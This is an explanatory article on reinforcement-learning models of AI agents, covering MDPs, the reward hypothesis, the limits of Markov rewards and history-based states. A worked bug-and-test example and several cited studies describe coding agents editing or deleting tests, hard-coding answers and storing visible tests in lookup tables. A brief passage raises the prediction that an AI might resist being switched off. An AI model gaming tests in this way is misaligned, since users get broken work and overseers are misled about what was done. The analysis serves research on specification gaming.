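# Reward-based models of AI agents: when they hold, where they fail and how to test them

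## What a reward-based model says about an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn it a high score. The system is called the agent, everything it acts on is its environment, and the score is the reward. The mathematics came from control engineering and operations research. Researchers have since applied it to robots, board games and, in the 2020s, the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

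A reward-based model is any description of an agent as choosing actions to maximise expected cumulative reward, that is, reward summed over time and averaged over chance. Engineers use such descriptions to specify what a system should do. Researchers also use them to explain what training does to a system and to forecast how more capable systems will behave. (The word "model" does double duty in this field. A reward-based model is a description, whereas a language model is a neural network, one of the things that people describe with it.)

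### The loop and its vocabulary

Chapter 3 of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's main textbook, gives the standard account. The agent and its environment interact in steps. At step $t$, the agent receives a state $S_t$ and picks an action $A_t$. The environment then returns a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. Steps need not take a fixed amount of time. A step may last a few milliseconds for a motor controller, or consist of one command and its output for a coding agent.

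The state is the information on which the agent bases its choice. It must have the Markov property, which means that once we know the current state and action, the earlier history adds nothing to our prediction of the next state and reward. A single frame of a video game fails this condition because it shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. Two successive frames may be enough. Sutton and Barto therefore treat the property as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything from the past that makes a difference to the future.

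Actions can be anything from the voltage on a motor to a decision to go to graduate school. The transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the expected reward for that action in that state as a single number. In the textbook account, the computation of reward counts as outside the agent even when it happens inside a robot's casing, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

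A Markov decision process, or MDP, is these four ingredients and a discount factor: the tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma)$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much a later reward counts. The quantity that the agent maximises in expectation is the return,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives on the fourth step counts as $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10. Discounting can be read as impatience or as a chance that the run will end. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) points out that the discounted sum equals the expected total reward when the run has a chance of $1-\gamma$ of ending after each step. A discount factor of 0.9 can therefore describe a patient agent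 whose run has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each step.

A policy is the rule that maps states to probabilities of actions, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward if the agent keeps to the policy. An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as that of any other policy in every state. Every finite MDP has at least one. Its value function $v_*$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation,

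$$v_*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_*(s') \Big].$$

In words, the best value attainable from a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted best value of wherever that action leads. There is one such equation for each state, and for $\gamma < 1$ the system has exactly one solution. Value iteration is a simple way to find it. It starts with a guess of zero for every state and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. An agent that has $v_*$ needs to look only one step ahead, because $v_*$ already accounts for later rewards.

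Exact solutions are rare outside small problems. Sutton and Barto say they depend on three assumptions that rarely hold in practice: accurate knowledge of the transition probabilities, enough computing power, and states with the Markov property. Backgammon meets the first and third, but it has about $10^{20}$ states, and they estimate that solving it exactly would have taken a computer of the time thousands of years. They regard optimality as an ideal that agents only approximate.

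### A bug, a test and two ways to pass

Suppose a coding agent faces a program with one failing test. A grader, which could be a program, a reward model or a person, gives a reward of 10 when the test passes and 0 until then. There are two states, *failing* and *passing*, and the run ends when the agent reaches *passing*. In *failing*, the agent can try to repair the bug or edit the test to accept the faulty output. Each repair attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the agent in *failing*, while editing the test always works. The discount factor is 0.9. All the numbers are invented.

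An agent that edits the test collects 10 at once, so the value of that policy is 10. For an agent that always repairs, call the value $V$. Half the time it gets 10 straight away, and half the time it is back where it started, one step later:

$$V = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times V = 5 + 0.45V, \qquad V = \frac{5}{0.55} \approx 9.09.$$

The Bellman equation for *failing* is $v_* = \max\{10,\; 5 + 0.45\,v_*\}$. Its solution is $v_* = 10$, since the second term, the value of making one honest attempt and then editing the test if it fails, is then only 9.5. The optimal policy therefore edits the test. An agent that always repairs the bug has a regret of about 0.91, which is the reward it loses by not following an optimal policy.

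The optimal policy can depend on details that a designer might set without much thought. With $\gamma = 1$, the value of always repairing rises to 10 and the two policies tie, because an agent that keeps repairing eventually passes and delay no longer reduces the value of the reward. A cap on the number of attempts breaks the tie in favor of editing. With at most three attempts, repairing succeeds with probability 0.875 and is worth 8.75. The designer can also change the grader so that in a fraction $d$ of runs it restores the original test before scoring, and an edited run then earns no reward. Editing is now worth $10(1-d)$, which drops below 9.09, the original value of always repairing, once $d$ passes about 0.091. Checking one run in ten is therefore enough to make honest repair optimal in this toy world.

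The example also contains a doubtful Markov assumption. It gives the fifth attempt at a repair the same chance of success as the first, which assumes that nobody learns anything from a failed attempt. A more accurate state would include what the earlier attempts revealed.

Agents behave this way outside toy worlds too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, has a category for changes to tests, assertions or expected outputs. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that modern agents often hard-code solutions to the tests that check their work, or exploit the tests themselves. Hiding the tests does not remove the problem. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examined frontier agents on hard problems where passing a hidden test suite was the reward, and found that they tended to obtain the answer rather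 than work it out. The general term is specification gaming, which means earning a high score by a route the designers did not intend, whatever the inner reason. Most papers on coding agents call it "reward hacking".

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Training starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, without any reward. Supervised finetuning then continues this next-token training on examples of good responses, including long worked chains of reasoning. After that, in reinforcement learning, the network writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable and those of low-scoring ones less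 so.

Graders come in several kinds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which one people prefer. The reward model's output serves as the reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT made this method standard in 2022. Developers call rewards verifiable when a program can check the answer, such as by checking a mathematical result or running unit tests.

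Reinforcement learning has grown from a small final step into a large part of model training. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December, Lambert (2026) estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 5 per cent as much processor time as pretraining. For Beam, a model from October 2026, he puts it at more than 170 per cent. Processor time somewhat overstates reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic, because much of that time is spent generating attempts. Lambert says current training uses roughly a million environments.

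The vocabulary of MDPs fits this process more or less well depending on what the language model is doing. In the formulation that DeepSeek used for R1, the state is the string of tokens so far, the action is the next token, the transition appends that token with certainty, and a reward of 1 or 0 arrives at the end. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that this formulation keeps little of the structure of a decision process. Only the model's own tokens change the state, and the algorithm spreads the final reward evenly over all of them. The whole response then amounts to a single choice, as in a contextual bandit. Lambert describes chatbot training this way in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with the prompt as the state, the complete response as the action, no transitions and usually no discounting.

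When a language model runs a command, the output comes from outside the network, and what the model can do next depends on the result. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) therefore treats the training of agents as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and single-response training as a degenerate MDP one step long. In a POMDP, the agent receives observations that depend on the state but does not receive the full state. To act well, it generally needs a memory of past observations and actions. Kaelbling and colleagues condense this memory into a belief state, which gives a probability for each state the world might be in.

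A coding agent fits this description closely. It sees the files it opens and the error messages it triggers, but not the hidden tests or the rest of the machine. Current papers routinely use the formalism. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, writes a language-model agent's policy as a function of the entire history of observations and actions.

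### Three uses of one model

People use the same equations for three different purposes, and arguments about them often go wrong because each side has a different purpose in mind.

One use of a reward function is to set a task. A designer writes the function hoping that whatever earns a high return is also what the designer wants. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis concerns this use. It claims that all goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a received scalar signal. The designer judges success by whether the score went up only when the work got better.

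A reward-based model can also describe a training process. Reward is then an input to an algorithm that changes a network's parameters, and the reward-based model succeeds if it correctly describes what that algorithm pushes towards. Even the formal objective often includes more than reward. Lambert gives the usual objective for training on human feedback as expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting network.

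The most ambitious use of a reward-based model is to predict how a trained system will behave. Someone who predicts that an advanced AI will resist being switched off, because it collects no reward while off, assumes that the trained network will maximise reward even in situations it may never have met in training. Whether the prediction is correct depends on how the network behaves in those situations.

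A reward-based model that succeeds at one job may fail at another. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents built software from a written specification, with a set of visible tests to work against. A prediction that the agents would score high on those tests would have been correct, since pass rates were uniformly high. But the tests were a poor statement of the task. The agents did worse on held-out tests, by a margin that grew with the complexity of the software, and some had stored the visible tests in lookup tables.

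Agents can also behave differently in the same MDP. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave coding agents programming problems in a setting where they could tamper with the tests. By the same calculation as in the bug example, tampering is the best action for every agent. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model in the comparison of proprietary agents that deleted or modified the test file, while Claude Sonnet 4 stood out for heuristic solutions. Solving the MDP an agent currently faces was therefore not enough to predict what it would do. The result does not refute every reward-based account of these systems, because their training rewards may have differed.

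Part of the reason is that the tuple leaves out facts about the agent. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the field has a standard mathematical model of the environment (the MDP and its variants) but no standard model of the agent. The tuple includes states, transitions and rewards, but not the network's memory, its computing budget or what it learned in pretraining. A designer can often set a task without these details, but someone forecasting the agent's behavior probably needs them.

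### What it means to call the model an approximation

People often respond to such gaps by saying that the model is only an approximation. That may well be right, but an approximation is known to be false in some respect, so they also have to state which cases it covers and how much error is tolerable. There also has to be a test that could show the error is larger than that. For example, the school formula for the period of a pendulum assumes small swings. A stopwatch is enough to check that the formula's answer is less than 1 per cent too short when the pendulum swings 20 degrees to either side, and about 15 per cent too short at 90 degrees.

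The bug example shows the equivalent for an agent. The model's range might be small repositories with one failing test and a grader of the kind described, and its error might be the gap between the predicted and observed share of runs in which the agent edits the test. To test the model, an experimenter could train copies of the agent under spot-check rates of 0, 5, 10 and 20 per cent. If the copies maximise the return, they should edit the test in nearly all runs at 5 per cent and almost none at 10, since editing stops giving the higher return at about 9 per cent. A gentle decline or no change would be evidence against the model for that use, and the size of the departure from the prediction would measure its error.

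Sutton and Barto ask students in an exercise whether the MDP framework is adequate to usefully represent all goal-directed learning tasks, and whether there are clear exceptions. For AI agents, we have to ask a similar question separately about using reward-based models to set tasks, describe training and predict how trained systems behave. In each case, the model might be a full theory of the agent, an approximation with limits we can state and check, or the wrong description.

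## Whether every goal can be written as a reward

In 2004, Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal a designer might set for an agent can be written as a reward. If it is true, a designer who gets the wrong behavior from a reward-maximising agent could in principle have written a better reward. Otherwise, some goals can't be expressed by any reward, however careful the designer is. Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal and what a reward has to do to express one.

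The hypothesis is true but not very interesting if a goal is defined as a single deterministic policy, meaning one prescribed action for each state. A reward of 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for every other action makes that policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, mention this definition but prefer a stricter one, because training often cannot find the optimal policy in complex environments, so a reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training does produce. Another drawback of the first definition is that a designer who can prescribe the right action in every state has little need of a learning agent.

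### Goals as preferences over outcomes

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines a goal as a preference relation over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Each outcome is a history, a finite sequence of observations and actions. The preferences may belong to the agent or to a designer who sees more than the agent does. The definition doesn't depend on the environment, so the agent still has to find out which histories it can bring about. One policy is at least as good as another if the lottery it produces over histories of length *n* is at least as good for every *n* from some point onward.

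They then show that a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action, can rank policies in the same way as a given preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four come from the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

Completeness means that of any two lotteries, the agent considers one at least as good as the other. Someone who likes apples and bananas equally satisfies it, but someone with no view on how they compare does not. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on values such as justice and mercy, which may not be comparable. A small improvement to one option can distinguish indifference from incomparability. If an agent that hears appeals were indifferent between a strict record and a lenient one, it would prefer the strict record once that record was slightly improved, whereas an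 agent that couldn't compare the two might still have no preference.

Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The goal of giving a group whatever its majority prefers can violate this requirement. Suppose three users rank three drafts as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Because these preferences form a cycle, no scoring of the drafts agrees with every majority.

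Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, must not change which of them is better. Limits on averages can violate this rule. Suppose an agent should finish as many jobs as it can without overspending on average. A fast run finishes one job and overspends by 1, while an idle run finishes none and saves 1. A coin toss between the two is better than a certain fast run, because only the coin toss is within budget on average. If each option is then replaced with an idle run half of the time, the coin toss becomes a one-in-four chance of a fast run and the certain fast run becomes a one-in-two chance. Both are now within budget, and the second finishes twice as many jobs on average, so the ranking reverses. Bowling and colleagues use the same numbers, without the jobs and budget, to show that constrained MDPs (maximise one reward subject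 to limits on others) fall outside the hypothesis.

Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives an example that violates continuity, in which one outcome is so unsafe that any gamble with a chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe gamble. Suppose A is a good safe outcome, B is a mediocre safe outcome and C is the unsafe one. A gamble between A and C is worse than B if C has any chance of happening and better than B if it has none, so no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

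A preference that satisfies these four axioms has a utility function $u$, which gives each history a number such that preferred lotteries have higher expected utility. We can turn $u$ into a reward by defining the reward for transition $t$ (an observation and an action) after history $h$ as the change in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward may depend on everything that happened earlier, which the agent or the designer may be unable to keep track of.

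The fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, removes this dependence. Write $t \cdot A$ for the lottery in which $t$ happens first and $A$ follows. For every transition $t$ there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,A,$$

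where $\sim$ stands for indifference. Taking expected utilities and rearranging gives a more readable form:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

Putting the same transition before two futures may shrink the difference in their utility, by a factor that depends only on that transition, but it can't reverse which future is better. If $B$ is the empty history, with utility 0, and $r(t)$ is the utility of $t$ on its own, the equation becomes $u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$. This has the same form as value in an MDP, except that the discount may vary between transitions.

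The hypothesis therefore holds for exactly the goals that satisfy the five axioms, and the remaining question is which goals people have. Experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others found that human choices often violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behavior that emerges in pursuit of it. This reply is weaker when designers express the goal through choices, as they do when people compare pairs of responses to train a reward model. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) does not dispute the theorem, but uses its axioms to argue that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a different sense from the one the hypothesis was meant to capture.

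### Two states, two actions

Abel, Dabney and colleagues had earlier studied the question for a fixed environment in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They imagine a designer, Alice, who knows the environment and wants to convey a task to a reward-maximising learner, Bob. Alice can specify a set of acceptable policies, an order on policies, or an order on trajectories of a fixed length. For example, she can use an order on trajectories to ask Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty. All policies here are deterministic. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set is optimal from the start state and every other policy does worse.

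For each way of specifying a task, they prove that some environments have tasks for which no Markov reward works. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), an overview of work on representing goals, restates the result for acceptable policies as if every finite environment had such a task. That is too strong, because in an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the others always works.

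Two states and two actions are enough for the proof. Suppose an agent drafts a document and then checks it, and can use tool 1 or tool 2 for either job. The designer wants an independent check, so the acceptable policies are exactly those that use different tools in the two states. Write $V_{12}$ for the value of drafting with tool 1 and checking with tool 2, and so on. If the state says only which job is under way, each value is a reward for the drafting choice plus a discounted reward for the checking choice, and therefore

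$$V_{11} + V_{22} = V_{12} + V_{21}.$$

Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal, with value $v$. The right-hand side is then $2v$. Neither term on the left can exceed $v$, so both must equal $v$, and all four policies are optimal.

The argument does not depend on the sum. If policy 12 is optimal, tool 1 is optimal for drafting and tool 2 for checking. If policy 21 is also optimal, tool 2 is optimal for drafting and tool 1 for checking. Each action is then optimal in each state, and any policy made up of optimal actions is optimal. Abel and colleagues point out that the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is, has no Markov reward either.

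They also consider a weaker standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. If only policy 22 is unacceptable, no reward makes the other three equal and 22 lower, but a reward of 1 for tool 1 and 0 for tool 2 puts all three above it. The independent check still has no suitable reward, because $V_{12}$ and $V_{21}$ cannot both be larger than $V_{11}$ and $V_{22}$ when the two sums are equal. Of the 15 non-empty sets of policies in this example, 9 have a reward under the strict standard and 13 under the weaker one.

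How much the failure matters depends on what the designer needs. The task implies four comparisons between an acceptable and an unacceptable policy. To rank 12 above 11, the reward must be higher for checking with tool 2 than with tool 1, but to rank 21 above 22, it must be lower. The other two comparisons conflict in the same way over drafting. The best Markov reward therefore gets two of the four comparisons right, which is no better than guessing. A designer who only wants documents with an independent check can still use a Markov reward. Rewarding tool 1 for drafting and tool 2 for checking makes an acceptable policy optimal, though the agent is no longer free to swap the tools.

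Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to a violation of temporal $\gamma$-indifference, since the drafting choice determines which of the two checking choices is better. The usual remedy is to enlarge the state so that it records which tool made the draft. A reward of 1 for switching tools then expresses the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives a longer example, in which an agent in a simulated office earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing sub-tasks in a fixed order. A reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress, supplies the memory. However, the number of states can multiply with each relevant past event, and the agent needs access to the record. A language model often has this record already, because its state can be the whole text so far, and a grader can read the complete transcript.

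### Finding a reward or showing there is none

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, it first computes how often each relevant policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. This makes the value linear in the unknown rewards, so the task becomes solving a set of linear constraints.

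The acceptable policies must tie with one another and must beat, by a margin $\epsilon$, every near miss, meaning an unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. Checking the near misses is enough because one can improve any suboptimal policy by changing one state at a time until it is optimal, and for an unacceptable policy that path has to pass through a near miss. A linear program then finds the rewards that maximize $\epsilon$. If the maximum is positive, those rewards express the task. For the independent check, the constraints force $\epsilon$ to zero, which proves that no reward expresses that task.

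The algorithm runs in polynomial time if rewards can take any value. When rewards are restricted to a limited set of values, Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. Alice also has to supply the full transition function and a list of the acceptable policies, so the method suits small models better than real deployments. Her result may not carry over to other environments, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them.

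To see how common the problem is, they ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings some sets had no reward, and the share without one grew as the policies in a set became less alike. We should expect some sets to have no reward, because a set of optimal policies always consists of every combination of the permitted actions in each state, as an appendix to the 2024 version of *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows. With four states, three actions and every state reachable, only $7^4 = 2{,}401$ of about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ sets of deterministic policies meet this condition. But hardly any of those sets resembles a goal a person would have, so neither the experiment nor the count measures how often designers run into the problem.

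### Several objectives

Skalse and Abate study goals that designers are more likely to have. They treat a task as a ranking of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. They begin with tasks that have several objectives. The designers of a robot taxi, for instance, may care about safety, punctuality and energy use. Give each objective its own reward $R_i$, and let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under that reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a rule for combining these returns only if the rule ranks policies the same way as a weighted sum, $w_1 J_1 + \dots + w_k J_k$.

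The proof uses the discounted frequencies from the algorithm above, written for policy $\pi$ as a vector $m(\pi)$, so that $J_i(\pi) = R_i \cdot m(\pi)$. If a single reward $R$ reproduces the combined ranking, its return $R \cdot m(\pi)$ can depend on $m(\pi)$ only through $J_1, \dots, J_k$. Small changes of policy can move $m(\pi)$ in every direction that the environment allows, so this must hold throughout the space of such vectors. A linear function that depends on a vector only through $k$ other linear functions is a weighted sum of them.

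One example is the goal of maximizing the lower of two scores. One policy scores 1 and 0, another scores 0 and 1, and a third, which mixes the two, averages 0.5 on both. The third is best for this goal because its lower score is 0.5, while the others have a lower score of 0. Under a weighted sum, however, its value is the average of the other two policies' values, so it cannot beat both. For similar reasons, strict priorities and constraints cannot be written as weighted sums, except in degenerate cases such as a constraint that every policy meets.

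Markov rewards also cannot make a random policy the only optimal one. If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, for example, so is always playing rock. A chatbot designer who wants three kinds of opening to appear equally often has the same problem when scoring responses one at a time. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting network can produce a mixture, but it depends on the policy's own probabilities and is not a reward for an outcome.

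One reply is to use several rewards without combining them. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. For the independent check, a designer can give one reward for each use of tool 1 and a separate reward for each use of tool 2, and require both returns to be above zero. The only deterministic policies that qualify are those that switch tools. An agent that tosses a coin to choose the tool for each job would also qualify, though it would often fail to switch. Miura gives no algorithm for checking whether a given set meets the paper's conditions.

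Shakerinava and colleagues show that if one drops continuity and keeps the other axioms, strict priorities can be expressed as vector rewards, which the agent compares entry by entry. If one outcome is unacceptable, the agent first compares the probability of avoiding it and uses expected reward only to break ties. Optimal policies in this setting keep many convenient properties of the single-reward case that are lost in constrained MDPs. But an agent that estimates risk from experience will almost never find two routes with exactly the same risk, so it will almost never consider the reward. If the designer tells it to ignore small differences in risk, the agent is again trading safety against reward.

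No reward captures this goal exactly, but a single reward with a large penalty for accidents may work as well in practice as a strict priority on avoiding them. Suppose expected returns before the penalty lie between 0 and 100, and the accident risks of any two policies are either equal or at least 0.1 percentage points apart. A penalty of more than 100,000 per accident then ranks the policies exactly as the strict priority would. If the risks can be closer than that, the agent may accept a slightly higher risk in exchange for more reward.

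### Risk and possibility

Expected return also ignores how much a policy's returns vary. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a cautious designer may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution by applying a concave function to the payoff, so that each extra unit adds less. Skalse and Abate prove that the return of one Markov reward can never be such a function of another's. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so both rewards lead to the same choices between gambles.

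The theorem covers all trajectories, including those that cannot occur in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each end point, a designer can make the reward at each end point any concave function of the return along that path. But the designer must know the tree in detail, and the same reward would lead to different behavior in other environments.

Bowling and colleagues describe a case in which a risk-averse agent needs memory. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its goal is to maximize the average total reward minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, which scores $1.5 - 0.25\lambda$. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which scores higher when $\lambda$ is above 2. The agent can follow this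 second policy only if its state records the first reward.

They attribute the failure to temporal $\gamma$-indifference and propose enlarging the state to fix it. With a larger state, a reward can express the cautious policy but not the goal behind it, because a variance penalty also violates independence. For example, a certain total of 2 is better than a certain total of 1. Independence requires this order to stay the same when each option is mixed equally with a certain total of 1. But the first mixture is an even chance of 1 or 2, which for $\lambda > 2$ is worse than the second, a certain 1.

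Other instructions concern what an agent is able to do. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent may never go back, but it must always be able to. Whether a step breaks this rule depends on the transition function. For example, a coding agent can reverse a file deletion only if there is a backup, though the delete command is the same either way. The state could record whether a backup exists, but that would deal with only this hazard.

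An ordinary reward can express a modal task in any single known environment. If the agent must always be able to return to its starting state, for example, the designer can work out which states allow this and penalise entering the others. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task doesn't actually depend on what is possible in the environment. They consider a reward built for one known environment unsatisfactory, because the designer must analyse that environment by hand and much of the point of reinforcement learning is to set tasks in unknown environments.

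The 2024 appendix sketches an alternative. While learning its main task, the agent also learns to estimate how well it could return from each state, and it earns no reward for entering a state from which return is impossible. The designer no longer needs to supply the map, but the reward depends on the agent's own estimates, which will be poor early in training. The appendix reports no experiments with this method.

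### A reward can exist and be of little use

Discounting, like modal tasks, gives a case where a reward exists and may not help. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The agent can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back. The designer assigns utilities of 100 to the low path, 0 to the middle and 50 to the high one, and further utilities to routes that change paths. No reward on these three states with a fixed discount factor reproduces all the utilities. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the model that fits the optimal policy assigns −30 to the low path and −20 to the middle one, which reverses the designer's ordering of the two.

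Pitis derives a more general rule from seven axioms, in which the discount depends on the state and the action:

$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}[U(s', \Pi)].$$

Here $U(s, a\Pi)$ is the utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\Pi$ afterwards. The factor $\Gamma$ may exceed 1 for some steps, giving more weight to what follows, as long as the future is still discounted in the long run. This can represent the preferences in the cliff example, but the designer must now specify two functions, the reward and the discount, and the results are sensitive to the discount. Even when the discount factor is constant, raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a steady income by 11 per cent. A variable discount does not help with the independent check either, because multiplying by a positive factor cannot reverse a preference.

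Pitis also proves that, for any goal that satisfies the axioms and has an optimal policy, and for any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, some reward makes that policy optimal:

$$R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U^*(s')].$$

But $U^*$ is the utility of acting optimally from that point on, so a designer has to solve the problem before writing the reward. The formula also guarantees only that the best policy ranks first. It can put two imperfect policies in the wrong order, so an agent that never reaches the optimum may raise its score while doing worse by the designer's standards.

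Even when two rewards have the same optimal policies, one may be easier to learn from. Designers often add bonuses for progress. A bonus of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but other bonuses may change them. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who values each improvement on the previous day's time but does not mind slower days. The runner's best plan is to keep slowing down and improving again. Abel and Ho also compare representations of goals by what they can express and what they make easy to compute. In their table, risk-sensitive and constrained objectives can express more than Markov reward. Markov reward is appealing largely because it suits methods such as value iteration.

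Many rewards are bad for reasons unrelated to these impossibility theorems. The visible tests in *SpecBench* were a poor reward, but more thorough tests would have been a better reward of the same kind, so the designer's problem was to find the right one.

A designer can check which problem is present by ranking pairs of complete runs, fitting the best Markov reward to some of the pairs and counting how many of the others it ranks wrongly. If the errors fall when the reward can depend on more of the history, the state was too small. If they persist when it can depend on the whole history, the cause may be too little data, inconsistent rankings or a goal that depends on what the agent could have done. The designer would also have to compare batches of runs to detect limits on averages or a dislike of variance, because these affect only rankings of lotteries over runs. The error rate does not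 measure the regret an agent would incur by optimising the fitted reward. Skalse and Abate leave open how large that regret can be when a single reward stands in for several objectives.

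## When a history can be reduced to a state

The two-state model of the bug example gives every repair attempt a 0.5 chance of success, however many have failed. Suppose that half of the bugs are easy, with a 0.9 chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 0.1 chance. The first attempt still succeeds half of the time. But a failure is evidence that the bug is hard, so after one failure the second attempt has only a 0.18 chance of success.

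This matters to a designer who relies on spot checks. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of always repairing falls from 9.09 to 7.58. In the two-state model, checking one run in ten makes honest repair optimal. With the mixture of bugs, the optimal policy at that rate is to attempt one repair and edit the test if that fails, so the agent edits the test in half of all runs. For an agent that remembers its failures, the designer would have to check about 47 per cent of runs to make never editing the optimal policy.

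The two-state model lacks the Markov property because its states leave out information. If $H_t$ is the full history up to step $t$, the property requires

$$P(S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid H_t, A_t) = P(S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t).$$

The state has to include the missing information. In a video game, for example, one frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so the state needs a second frame. Here, adding a count of failed attempts is enough.

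### Counting the whole history as the state

Hutter (2014) notes in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* that any environment formally becomes an MDP if the state is everything the agent has observed and done so far. The state then leaves out no history that could improve a prediction.

If the whole history is treated as the state, no state ever recurs, because each step makes the history longer. With only two actions and two possible observations per step, there are about a trillion possible histories after 20 steps. The Bellman equation still holds, but it relates the value of each history to the values of longer ones. Hutter points out that the lack of recurring states rules out any learning method based on how often the agent has visited a state.

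If the state is defined as the entire history, the Markov property is true by definition. An agent can then apply what it learned from one history to another only by assuming that the two are alike in some relevant way. A neural network makes this assumption implicitly, through its architecture and earlier training, and the assumption could be false.

In some processes, a much shorter state can replace the full history with little or no loss. Hutter's examples include chess against an opponent whose strategy never changes, where the current position is enough, and classical physics, where two successive snapshots are approximately enough. A tally of past results is enough in a bandit problem (a repeated choice between options with fixed but unknown payoffs), and the belief state is enough in a POMDP. But Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, describes the real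 world as non-Markovian, because people can't learn everything relevant about the past from their most recent observations. A practical state for a real task will usually lose something, so we need to know how much that loss can matter.

### How large the error can be

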